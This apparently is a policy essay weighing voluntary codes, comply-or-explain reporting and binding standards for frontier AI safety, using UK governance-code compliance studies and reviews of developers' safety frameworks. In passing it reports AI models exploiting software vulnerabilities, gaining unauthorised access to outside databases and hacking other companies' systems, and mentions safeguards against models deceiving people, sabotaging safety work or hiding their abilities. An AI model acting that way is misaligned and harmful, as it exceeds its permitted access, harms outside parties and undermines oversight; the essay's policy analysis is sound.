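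The companies seem to regard voluntary codes more as adequate for now than as a permanent solution. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the September commitment a start, and its text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The voluntary position is easier to defend if it claims only that it is too early to legislate, because its supporters then need to show only that rules written today would be bad.

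### Require reporting but not compliance

Supporters of a reporting duty accept much of this criticism of detailed law. They agree that developers know more than officials and that today's best practice may turn out to be wrong, but they do not think this means developers should be free to say nothing.

The British version of the argument starts from the differences between companies. In his 2015 speech, Bischoff said flexibility had made it possible to set "more demanding standards than can be done through hard rules". He welcomed the 94% figure because it meant the vast majority of companies met those standards. But he did not treat full compliance as the goal. He reminded companies and investors that complying without considering what was appropriate reduced the flexibility the system was meant to provide.

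Frontier developers differ at least as much as listed companies do. Some run their models on their own servers, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. A sensible provision for developers that run their own models is to monitor how customers use them and cut off those who abuse them. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do this once people have downloaded them. A statute would have to exempt such developers, ban them from publishing weights, or weaken the requirement until everyone could meet it. A code could keep the provision and let them explain what they do instead, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

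A comply-or-explain code can also set stricter standards than a statute, because developers can depart from it if they explain why. The EU Code of Practice recommends giving outside evaluators at least twenty business days with a new model. A statute that required this for every release would delay urgent security fixes, so legislators would probably choose a shorter period or add several exceptions. A comply-or-explain code could set the period at thirty days, since a developer with a good reason to move faster could give that reason.

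In the American debate, the main argument for reporting is that it produces evidence. Singer and colleagues warn against making rules too early, but add that waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. Waiting has become harder to justify because risks that were hypothetical a few years ago have materialised. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and serious as models improve.

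Their answer is "trust but verify", the approach behind California's law, in which public bodies check what companies disclose. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the aim is to build evidence for future regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology. Because public bodies check the disclosures, the approach doesn't rely only on developers' good faith. But those bodies need the skill to do the checking, and Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

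Under California's law, each developer reports on its own framework, so a regulator cannot easily count how many developers depart from a given practice. A common code would make this possible. If eight out of ten developers departed from the same provision and gave similar reasons, the provision would probably need revising. If only one did, the regulator would know to examine that developer first. Officials would have this evidence before deciding whether to make the practice compulsory.

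Martino Lena makes a similar argument for the EU. She thinks it "overly optimistic" to ask regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing this fast. But she also thinks developers present too many judgements as technical findings. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment and promising to accept no further loss of monitorability. No test can determine how much loss is acceptable, so this was a judgement about risk, and others could reasonably have decided differently.

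Her other example is Anthropic's policy on outside access. The company did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena concedes that both decisions may have been defensible, but she objects that the public depended on a company's good faith, or on its commercial interests happening to favour safety.

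The public list of judgements that she proposes for the next revision of the EU Code would let the AI Office see which choices most developers share, which companies regularly choose differently, and why. Outsiders could also challenge a choice, which is hard when it looks like a routine detail of method.

As far as the published debate shows, nobody has proposed a full comply-or-explain rule for frontier AI, though some existing rules and proposals come close. Martino Lena's list would specify which decisions developers should explain, but it would not recommend any particular decision, so developers would have no recommendation to depart from. California imposes a public duty but has no common code. The gap analysis in the EU guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote comes nearest, but it is optional and confidential.

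The case for applying the full model to AI is therefore partly an inference from company law, and one part of it does not transfer easily. Bischoff's last argument for the UK system was that companies report to shareholders, not regulators, so the people a board is meant to serve also judge it. But a frontier developer's safety practices are meant to protect the public, which does not elect the board. Supporters of a reporting duty need another audience in the shareholders' place, such as customers, insurers, public bodies or a regulator.

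### Require compliance

Supporters of binding standards think this gap invalidates the comparison. A badly run board mainly hurts the company's own investors, who can vote against the directors or sell their shares, but a dangerous model can hurt people who have no connection with its developer. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. Even if the developers had explained their safety practices better, the hacked companies would have had no say in them.

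Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that a race between developers is driving unsafe decisions that harm the American people. He said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the harm. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

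Governments do not usually let companies decide whether to protect outsiders from danger. Britain lets a listed company explain why its chair is not independent, but it does not accept an explanation from a factory owner whose building has no fire exits. On this view, comply or explain suits corporate governance because investors can look after themselves, but AI safety rules should be mandatory, like those on fire exits.

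An explanation also does not prevent a release. The developer with in-house testing could write an explanation that met all five of the FRC's criteria and still release the model on the same day. If its staff had missed a dangerous capability, the explanation would mostly help people investigate any resulting accident.

Competition makes this outcome more likely, because writing an explanation is much cheaper than delaying a product. Basu and Duball both cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives disregarded internal warnings about security months before the company's models hacked outside systems. If managers under commercial pressure can disregard their own staff's warnings, they can probably also approve a statement that a test was unnecessary.

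*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers be allowed to release a frontier model only after an independent body has audited it against a defined safety standard. Because the standard would bind everyone, companies could not bargain it down under competitive pressure. The essay argues that lighter regulation "cannot do this work" because it contains no binding standard. It accepts that a pause in development could, but argues that a pause would be costlier and harder to achieve. It cites as precedents the EU AI Act, which already requires assessments of this kind for high-risk AI systems, and the work of Brundage and colleagues, who have set out levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers.

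Other advocates would build on existing government measures. Riki Parikh, policy director of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, wants Congress to make participation in the June order's vetting scheme mandatory and extend it from cyber threats to all serious risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let developers keep writing their own safety frameworks but require every framework to meet minimum federal standards. This would address Wheeler's (2026) complaint in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the White House commitment leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A reporting duty alone would not address it unless someone also dealt with bad explanations. The legal scholars Andrew Keay and Marc Moore have criticised the UK system on that point.

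A binding standard can still leave room for judgement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of legal requirement. A principle might require frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, whereas a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator does not know exactly what behaviour would best serve its aim.

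The authors recommended starting mainly with mandatory principles, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers met them, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. They expected the regime to become more rule-based over time and thought that some requirements could be rules from the beginning. Their advice depends on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and those risks change rapidly
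- many safety practices are still at an early stage
- developers are best placed to invent better practices
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and access to information
- regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator wants.

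Schuett and colleagues say that a heavier use of rules might be better where these assumptions fail. A specific rule is therefore most attractive when the risk is familiar, the practice is settled, and the regulator knows what it wants. Incident reporting is well suited to such a rule. No new method is needed to tell the authorities within 72 hours that a model has broken into someone's computers, and it is hard to imagine a good reason for not telling them. Basic security for model weights may also be suitable, because much of it is ordinary computer security. Testing whether a model is hiding its abilities is poorly suited, because researchers are still working out how to do it.

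Supporters of binding standards can add that the list of settled practices has grown since 2024. The EU Code now describes outside evaluation in detail, including how many days the evaluators should have. That weakens the second assumption for some practices, though newer, more capable models may keep the first one true.

The fourth assumption, about incentives, is a reason to make even broad principles mandatory. Combined with the sixth, it is also a reason to depart from the British model, in which the FRC leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is good enough. Schuett and colleagues instead want regulators and third parties to examine whether a developer's practices are adequate, which is closer to the EU's Article 55.

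Many supporters of comply or explain would probably concede that some practices belong in hard law. The disagreement is then about how many, and the case for including many depends on whether anyone can write the standard. An auditor can stop an unsafe release only if the standard describes what counts as an unsafe model, and for the newest risks, writing that description may be the hardest part of the job.

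### Where the three positions part

The three sides disagree partly about values, such as how much risk a society should accept in return for faster progress. But much of the disagreement is about how companies, readers and governments would behave, and the three sides make different predictions on four points.

The three camps disagree about how informative developers' explanations would be. Supporters of a reporting duty expect reasons specific enough for readers to compare developers and for regulators to learn from. Supporters of voluntary codes expect lawyers to remove anything sensitive, and supporters of binding standards expect developers to make weak practices sound reasonable. If most explanations are boilerplate that would fit any company, the argument that reporting provides evidence for revising the code becomes much weaker, because such explanations don't show which provisions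 need to change.

Even a specific, honest explanation changes little if its readers have no power or reason to act on it. Supporters of binding standards doubt that any outsider can do for AI safety what shareholders are supposed to do for corporate governance. Supporters of reporting can answer that customers may go elsewhere and that public bodies can ask harder questions once they know what a developer has left out. The two sides also disagree about whether a regulator should judge the explanations itself. If it does, and can punish bad ones, the reporting duty comes close to being a binding standard.

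A reporting duty should make the most difference with developers that refuse to sign a voluntary code, because the code does nothing about them. Such a developer might adopt the practice to avoid explaining itself, or it might publish a paragraph of explanation without embarrassment and carry on as before. Supporters of voluntary codes fear that a duty to explain would force companies to comply, while supporters of binding standards fear that it would leave them free to do as they like. Both fears cannot be right about the same developer and the same provision. If the pressure to comply is strong, a reporting duty would achieve much of what a binding standard is for. If the pressure is weak, developers would have to do little more than write the explanation and give up some secrecy.

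**Reporting could lead to binding rules or delay them.** Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they expect disclosure to help lawmakers write better rules later. Those who want binding standards immediately have reason to fear that disclosure will delay them instead. After passing a reporting law, a legislature may feel that it has dealt with the problem, and developers can cite their reports as proof that nothing more is needed. Opponents of regulation may worry that Singer and colleagues are right, since a published list of departures would show legislators which practices to make compulsory.

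## Do companies explain their departures? The UK record

Most large British companies follow most of the Code. When they depart from it, they usually give reasons too vague for a reader to judge, and some depart without admitting it. The evidence comes from two academic studies covering 1998 to 2012 and from the FRC's annual reviews since 2020.

Bad reporting takes three forms. A company may disclose a departure without giving a reason, explain it with boilerplate, or claim to comply when it does not. Anyone who reads the annual report can spot a missing reason, but recognising boilerplate takes some judgement, and a false claim can be detected only by checking it against the facts. A safety code for AI developers would need a different safeguard against each.

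### How many companies depart

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) followed 245 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004. It left out financial companies because they answer to additional regulations. The researchers checked each annual report against eight provisions of the Combined Code, as the UK Code was then called, such as those on separating the chair from the chief executive, setting up an audit committee, and limiting executive directors' notice periods to a year.

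The sample covered 1,286 annual reports and eight provisions, giving 10,288 cases in which a company could comply or depart. Companies complied in 8,712 of them, or 84.7%. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% at the start of the period to 91.4% at the end. The share of companies departing from at least one provision fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% in 2004.

The researchers also left out the provisions on internal control and performance-related pay, because they lacked the information to tell whether companies complied. Internal control is probably the part of company governance closest to AI safety, so high compliance with the other provisions may not be a good guide to how well companies would comply with a safety code.

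Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, compared FTSE 350 reports from 2004/5 and 2011/12, covering about 270 companies in each year after excluding investment trusts and a few others. The share of companies that disclosed a departure fell from 75% to 47%, and the average number of departures among those companies fell from 2.6 to 2.0. The 75% figure is well above the 44% that Arcot and colleagues found for 2004, mainly because Shrives and Brennan counted departures from every provision, and from a stricter version of the code that had just come into force.

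Since 2020 the FRC has counted disclosed departures in a different sample of 100 companies each year. The table combines figures from the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2023), its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) and its announcement of the latest review in November 2026.

| Year of review | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
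| Companies disclosing at least one departure, out of 100 | 42 | 64 | 73 | 63 | 28 | 25 | 39 |

Much of the sharp fall after 2023 is due to Provision 38, which says that executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the workforce. The provision was new in the 2018 Code, and many executives had older contracts that promised them more. In the 2023 review, 36 companies disclosed a departure from it, and 31 of them said they had complied by the end of 2022 or would do so in 2023. By 2025, only three companies explained a departure from it.

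The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes the year's fall in departures "primarily" to Provision 38, on pensions. The published figures are consistent with that but do not prove it. In 2023, 63 companies disclosed departures, 33 from a single provision and 30 from several, and 36 of the 63 departed from Provision 38. If all 33 single departures concerned pensions, the count without Provision 38 would have been 30, close to the 28 in 2024. But if the 36 included all 30 companies with several departures, only six companies departed on pensions alone, and the count without Provision 38 would have been 57. Departures from the provisions on chair independence, chair tenure and the main board committees also fell in 2024, so pensions probably explain much of the drop, but not all of it.

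The rise from 25 to 39 in 2026 is larger than chance would usually produce. If nothing had changed among listed companies, two random samples of 100 would differ this much about one time in thirty. Departures probably did become more common, but the size of the increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 27 percentage points. The fall from 28 to 25 the year before could easily be due to chance.

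The new Code is the most likely cause of the rise, since the 2026 review was the first to cover reports under the 2024 version. When companies first reported against the 2018 Code, claims of full compliance also fell by 14 points, from 73% to 59%, according to Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020). Another possible cause is a change in the mix of companies. The FRC found slightly more departures among small companies, so a sample with more of them would show a higher total.

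### Departures without a reason

Arcot and colleagues found that companies gave no explanation for 17% of departures, and that this proportion hardly changed over the period. The code allows companies to depart from its provisions only if they explain why, so these companies were breaking the one compulsory part of the system.

Companies were most likely to leave a departure unexplained when almost all other companies complied with the provision. By 2004, 98% of companies met the provision that outside directors should make up at least a third of the board, and 95% met the one that most outside directors should be independent. Over the whole period, companies gave no reason for more than a quarter of their departures from each of these provisions. The few remaining companies may have had no good reason to give. The researchers suggested making both provisions compulsory, since few companies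 would have to change and those few were explaining so little.

Most companies that had complied and then stopped gave no reason. In the whole dataset, Arcot and colleagues found one such company that gave a specific, verifiable reason that was not temporary.

Shrives and Brennan used a wider category, which also included explanations that described a departure without saying exactly why it had happened. This category made up 30% of explanations in 2004/5 and 27% in 2011/12. The two researchers noticed that companies often gave no reason for departures they had corrected by the end of the year. Such a company might say only that it had since appointed the missing director, when it should also have explained why the seat had been empty for months. In 2024 the FRC was still finding companies that did this, as well as companies that explained one departure and ignored another.

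A regulator could reduce unexplained departures with little effort by prescribing the form of the report. Shrives and Brennan proposed a table in which a company would name each provision it had not followed, summarise it, give a detailed reason, explain how its own approach still ensured good governance, and say whether it meant to comply in future. An empty cell would be obvious. The same form would suit an AI code, but it would not stop a developer from filling the cells with boilerplate.

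### Reasons that would fit any company

To measure boilerplate, Arcot and colleagues sorted departures by whether the company gave no explanation, a general one, or a specific one. A specific explanation had to include a detail about the company's own circumstances that a reader could verify.

The drug company GlaxoSmithKline provides one of the specific examples. In 2002 its executive directors had two-year notice periods, although the code recommended a year or less. The company explained that the directors' contracts restricted them from working for competitors, to protect its intellectual property, and that the payments due on dismissal were fair compensation for those restrictions. Reuters provides a general example. In 1999 it had not named a senior independent director (an outside director, other than the chair, to whom people can take concerns) "because it considers such an appointment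 to be unnecessary at present".

The researchers did not assess whether a company's reasons made business sense. But GlaxoSmithKline gave an argument that shareholders could dispute if they thought two years' notice was too generous, whereas Reuters stated only its conclusion.

Even by this lenient test, companies gave a specific explanation for only about 20% of departures. They gave an unconvincing one for about 60% and none for the rest. Companies without a senior independent director gave specific reasons most often, in more than 40% of cases. Their reasons were also the most varied, with some citing a risk of dividing the board and others the strength of their existing outside directors. Companies that departed from the provisions on nomination committees, which propose new directors, gave specific reasons in only 14% of cases.

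Specific explanations became more common after 2001, perhaps because the collapse of the American companies Enron and WorldCom had drawn attention to governance. But individual companies did not get better at explaining. Most kept the same explanation from year to year until they switched to full compliance, and those with poor explanations switched sooner. The average explanation improved largely because the companies with the worst ones had started complying fully.

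Shrives and Brennan found no general improvement in the following years. The share of explanations that were not specific was 55% in 2004/5 and 60% in 2011/12, a change small enough to be chance. (Their text describes these as percentages of companies, but their table counts explanations.) Among the largest 100 companies, the share that were specific seemed to improve, from 39% to 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the next 250, it fell from 47% to 35%, a statistically significant drop. These figures are higher than the one-fifth that Arcot and colleagues found for most provisions, but this is not evidence of progress, because the two studies covered different provisions and relied on their own researchers' judgement.

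The number of specific explanations may matter more than the percentages, because supporters of a reporting duty for AI hope regulators will use explanations to identify which provisions need revising. In Britain, that number fell from 194 to 84 because far fewer companies departed from the code, which left regulators with less to learn from.

The average explanation did get longer, from 74 words to 87. But 12% of those in 2011/12 had fewer than 30 words, and the shortest had eight. The researchers' pilot study had found that fewer than 30 words were too few to describe the circumstances adequately.

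Shrives and Brennan also tested whether companies copied one another. They took 32 explanations for having the same person as chair and chief executive and ran them through Turnitin, which universities use to detect plagiarism. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but the shared words came from the Code itself. About a third matched student essays, presumably because the students had quoted the companies. One matched an FRC report that had praised the explanation as "succinct", although Shrives and Brennan considered it limited and general. There was little sign that companies copied one another's reasons, but the sample was small and the software would miss companies that gave the same empty reason in different words.

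Some general reasons are informative, though. Shrives and Brennan summarise a study by Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2013), who sorted 715 British and German explanations into twelve types. Some types were deficient and others referred to the company's own situation, but three were principled justifications, which object to the provision itself. A reviewer who looks only for company-specific detail would probably mark these down, but in AI they could be among the most useful explanations. If a developer declined to run a recommended test because it did not measure the danger it was meant to, the reason would apply to every developer, and the code's drafters would need to know.

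The FRC has also criticised the quality of companies' explanations. In guidance published in February 2021, it reported that its first sample under the 2018 Code contained 74 cases of non-compliance and only four high-quality explanations. None of the 16 companies that departed from Provision 9, on the independence of the chair, gave a satisfactory explanation. The FRC's 2023 review found a slight improvement but "too many examples of unconvincing boilerplate reporting". In 2024 some companies were still justifying a chair's long tenure by citing experience and knowledge, which, the FRC pointed out, any board member should have.

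The FRC (2025) was more positive in November 2025, announcing that companies were "increasingly providing clear, meaningful and context-specific explanations". However, some explanations in the underlying review were still narrow and unclear. A year later the FRC judged the quality "inconsistent" and said it still needed improvement, although some companies in the 2026 sample explained their alternative, its risks and how long it would last. None of the later announcements gives a count like the four out of 74, so it is hard to tell how much the quality of explanations has changed since 2020.

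Even the specific explanations that the FRC cites as good examples can leave room for doubt. The 2023 review commends the packaging company Smurfit Kappa, whose chair had been on the board for more than the recommended nine years. The company had reviewed his tenure and consulted shareholders, who re-elected him in 2022 with more than 93% of the votes cast. It had also set a final date of 2025 and described the search for his successor. But the passage names no particular risk of keeping him, and it refers readers to the previous year's report for the full rationale.

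The 2025 review offers a "more robust" model explanation for companies that put off an external review of the board. The company in the example, which had been due for one in 2021, explained that it had used internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024 instead, because so many directors had changed that an outsider's review would be of limited benefit. A sceptical investor might think that a board with so much turnover needed an outsider more than most. The explanation doesn't make the delay a good idea, but it gives investors enough information to challenge it, which is about as much as a rule on the quality of explanations can achieve.

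### Companies that claim to comply

Researchers can count missing or boilerplate explanations only where a company has admitted to a departure, and the FRC has found many companies that had not admitted to theirs. In its 2021 guidance, it mentions companies that failed to acknowledge a breach of the nine-year limit on a chair's tenure, including one whose chair had been on the board for more than 20 years. Other companies claimed to comply with the provision on describing the pay committee's work but left out required items, such as how they had consulted the workforce.

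Pensions give the best idea of how many departures go undeclared. In the 2020 sample, 11 companies disclosed a departure from Provision 38. According to the FRC's guidance, however, a majority of the 100 companies had not brought all their executives' pensions into line, so at least 40 must have departed from the provision without declaring it.

By 2023 the number of companies that declared a departure had risen to 36, and the FRC found another 11 that should have. The total of 47 companies departing from the code was slightly lower than in 2020, even though the number declaring a departure had more than tripled. Much of the rise in disclosed departures between 2020 and 2022 may also reflect greater honesty rather than worse behaviour. Anyone who uses such counts to judge an AI code should expect the same problem, because the developer that discloses the most departures may simply be the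 most candid.

Some of these false claims probably reflected wishful reading more than dishonesty. All 11 companies in 2023 gave a date by which their executives' pensions would be fully in line, and seven explained that one director's already was, so a careful reader could have worked out that they did not yet comply. By 2024 there were far fewer undeclared departures, though the FRC still found a few. It had also been complaining for years about companies that said they had complied "except as set out below" without indicating which provisions they had not followed.

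HSF Kramer's *FRC annual review of the UK Corporate Governance Code* (2020), a law firm's briefing, reports that the FRC was concerned by the unexpectedly high number of companies claiming full compliance in the first year of the 2018 Code. Arcot and colleagues checked the specific explanations in their data where they could and found that some were inaccurate.

Auditors could have challenged false claims, but Shrives and Brennan found that none raised a concern about any company in 2004/5 or 2011/12. At the time, auditors had to review companies' compliance with nine provisions, including the one on who sits on the audit committee. The companies studied departed from that provision 81 times in 2004/5 and 34 times in 2011/12. Nearly all the auditors used the same standard wording, and several made errors in it. In 2004/5, six companies' audit reports referred to a list of seven provisions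 from an older version of the code, and in 2011/12 five cited the wrong edition.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The auditors only had to check that companies disclosed their departures, not assess the reasons. Shrives and Brennan examined only companies that had disclosed at least one departure, so in many cases an auditor may have had nothing to report. A fairer test would look at the auditors of companies that wrongly claimed full compliance, but the study excluded every company that claimed full compliance. Still, the outdated wording suggests that some auditors treated the review as a formality.

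The FRC could catch these companies because the evidence was in their own annual reports, which list directors' pension contributions and the dates they joined the board. A developer's safety report might say that outside experts had tested a model thoroughly, but nobody could confirm this from the report alone. False claims would therefore be harder to detect in AI than in corporate governance, unless an auditor or a regulator could see the developer's internal records.

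### Which companies explain worst

Studies from two other countries, both summarised by Shrives and Brennan, suggest that poor reporting follows a pattern. Hooghiemstra (2012) scored the explanations of Dutch listed companies from 2005 to 2009 (331 annual observations), giving one point for no explanation, two for a generic one and four for one specific to the company. Companies scored lower if they had weaker boards, more debt, more dispersed ownership or fewer financial analysts following them.

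In Germany, Andres and Theissen (2008) looked at a recommendation that companies publish each executive's pay. The executives themselves decided whether their company would follow it. Among 150 listed companies in 2002 and 2003, those that paid their executives more than average were less likely to comply.

Both findings are correlations, so they do not show that closer scrutiny would have produced better reports. But they make it risky to judge a reporting duty by its average result. If developers behave like these companies, the best explanations will come from those that analysts and journalists already watch closely, and the worst from those with weak internal oversight, about which readers would most want information.

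### Is rising compliance a success?

Defenders of the UK system can reply that its purpose is to improve how companies are run, and that adopting a recommended practice serves this purpose better than explaining a departure from it. Despite their criticism, Arcot and colleagues call the very high number of compliant companies the Code's "great achievement". Compliance rose most on the two practices where the 1998 code went further than its predecessor. The share of companies that limited directors' notice periods to a year rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%.

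Pensions are a more recent example. In 2020 most of the sampled companies paid at least some executives larger pension contributions than the Code recommended, and five years later only three disclosed that they still did. Many had departed from the Code only to honour old contracts until they ran out. A law could have allowed for this, but only if Parliament had foreseen the difficulty and written an exemption.

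If few companies depart, bad explanations also do less damage. With compliance at around 90%, the findings of Arcot and colleagues imply that companies failed to justify a departure in about eight cases in every hundred. Shrives and Brennan report that by 2012 the FRC itself was suggesting that getting better explanations from the few companies that still departed might not be worth the effort.

Others argue that much of this compliance is box-ticking. Sir Jon Thompson, then the FRC's chief executive, wrote in 2020 that the aim of reporting too often appeared to be "to claim strict compliance with the Code", according to IAS Plus' *FRC disappointed with the response to the 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code* (2020). Shrives and Brennan argue that companies may be complying to avoid scrutiny. In 2024 the FRC said it had heard that companies were afraid to explain departures because shareholders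 would vote against them.

Companies repeated the same weak reason and then complied all at once, which partly supports this view. If investors had been reading explanations and pressing for better ones, a company's explanations should have improved before it complied, or it should have persuaded investors and continued to depart from the code. Arcot and colleagues concluded that any pressure on companies was to comply, even though specific explanations were associated with higher share returns. For years, some companies felt little pressure either to comply or to explain themselves better. The supermarket group Morrison, for example, departed from six of the eight provisions and explained itself poorly or not at all.

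Nobody has shown that the extra compliance did harm. None of these studies compares companies that complied reluctantly with similar ones that held out for a better arrangement. Almost no companies stopped complying for a good, lasting reason, but this is consistent with two explanations. Companies may rarely have needed the freedom to depart, in which case a simple rule would have worked almost as well, or they may have needed it and been afraid to use it.

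How easily a company can claim compliance without changing its practices probably depends on the provision. This is hard with notice periods, because a director's contract either allows more than a year's notice or does not. A company can much more easily claim to have described its pay committee's work properly when it has not, and the FRC caught companies doing so. In an AI code, a provision that gives outside evaluators twenty days with each new model would resemble the one on notice periods. If the code only required developers to consider severe risks thoroughly, nearly all of them could declare compliance without changing anything.

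## How well do frontier developers report on safety now?

Frontier developers' safety reporting has the same three failures as British governance reporting, though in different proportions. Several large developers publish no safety framework. The leading ones publish long documents but word many of their main commitments too vaguely for a reader to check. In some cases, a developer did not do what its document said.

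The comparison is loose because AI developers have no common code to depart from. Researchers have had to write their own checklists to measure developers against, and a gap in a developer's framework may not break any rule.

### What the scores show

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research organisation SaferAI. It uses 65 criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. One criterion is whether the company has set out the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons.

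Scores on each criterion run from 0%, if the framework does not mention it, to 100% for exemplary treatment. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any score.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

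| Area | Median score | Score for the best text on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding how much to accept | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. The gap between that score and companies' actual scores is widest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and board risk committees, yet only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail, so the low governance scores probably reflect companies' choices. In risk analysis, even the best passages would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has developed the methods yet. The drafters of an AI code could therefore start with firm provisions on governance, where developers would find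 it hardest to justify departing from them.

Companies did worst on risks that nobody has encountered before. Nine of the twelve scored zero on processes for finding new kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since other industries took decades to develop the practices it describes. They also scored only what companies wrote, so a developer would score badly if its good practices were unpublished, and well if it made detailed promises but broke them. The study is therefore a reasonable measure of how much an outsider can learn from a framework, but a poor measure of safety.

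For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The last four have not published a framework, although Mistral and Z.ai promised to do so at the Seoul summit.

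The grades look more favourable than SaferAI's percentages, but the scales are too different to show any improvement. The two rankings are broadly similar, but this is only weak confirmation because the institute organised its evidence on frameworks around SaferAI's categories. The institute's reviewers found that the leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

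*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader measure that covers matters such as training data as well as safety, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford's AI institute announced the result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page explains that the researchers had made several indicators stricter and that four of the 13 companies were new to the index. Some of the fall must come from those changes, but the two averages alone cannot show how much.

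### Frameworks that became vaguer

Successive versions of the same framework give better evidence of a trend. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and two of xAI's, and each company committed to less in the later version.

The earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework included a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The later version says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the final version in August dropped this commitment. Neither company clearly justified the changes. Their practices may have stayed the same, but readers could no longer check.

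Anthropic made a larger retreat and explained it. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped a promise to pause development on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. According to GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company mainly argued that the risk depends on what all developers do and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

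One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. But Anthropic gave reasons that its critics can dispute, much as GlaxoSmithKline did when it explained its directors' long notice periods. That is better reporting than quietly changing "will" to "may", even if the decision was wrong.

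### The record under California's law

Developers covered by SB 53 have had to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The company said in its announcement that it had endorsed SB 53 partly because the law left developers flexibility in how to implement safety measures.

OpenAI published its dedicated document on 28 May, almost five months after the deadline (OpenAI 2026). It may still have met the deadline, because its older Preparedness Framework was already public, and in February the company said that it was complying with the law. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published frameworks in 2025, although the latest xAI version listed by the Future of Life Institute dates from August of that year, before the governor signed SB 53.

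California does not appear to have published its own assessment of who met the deadline. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The committee had described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach".

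The first public allegation of a breach came in February, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, that rating called for special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

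OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that this model lacked it. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The state Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public finding seems to have followed.

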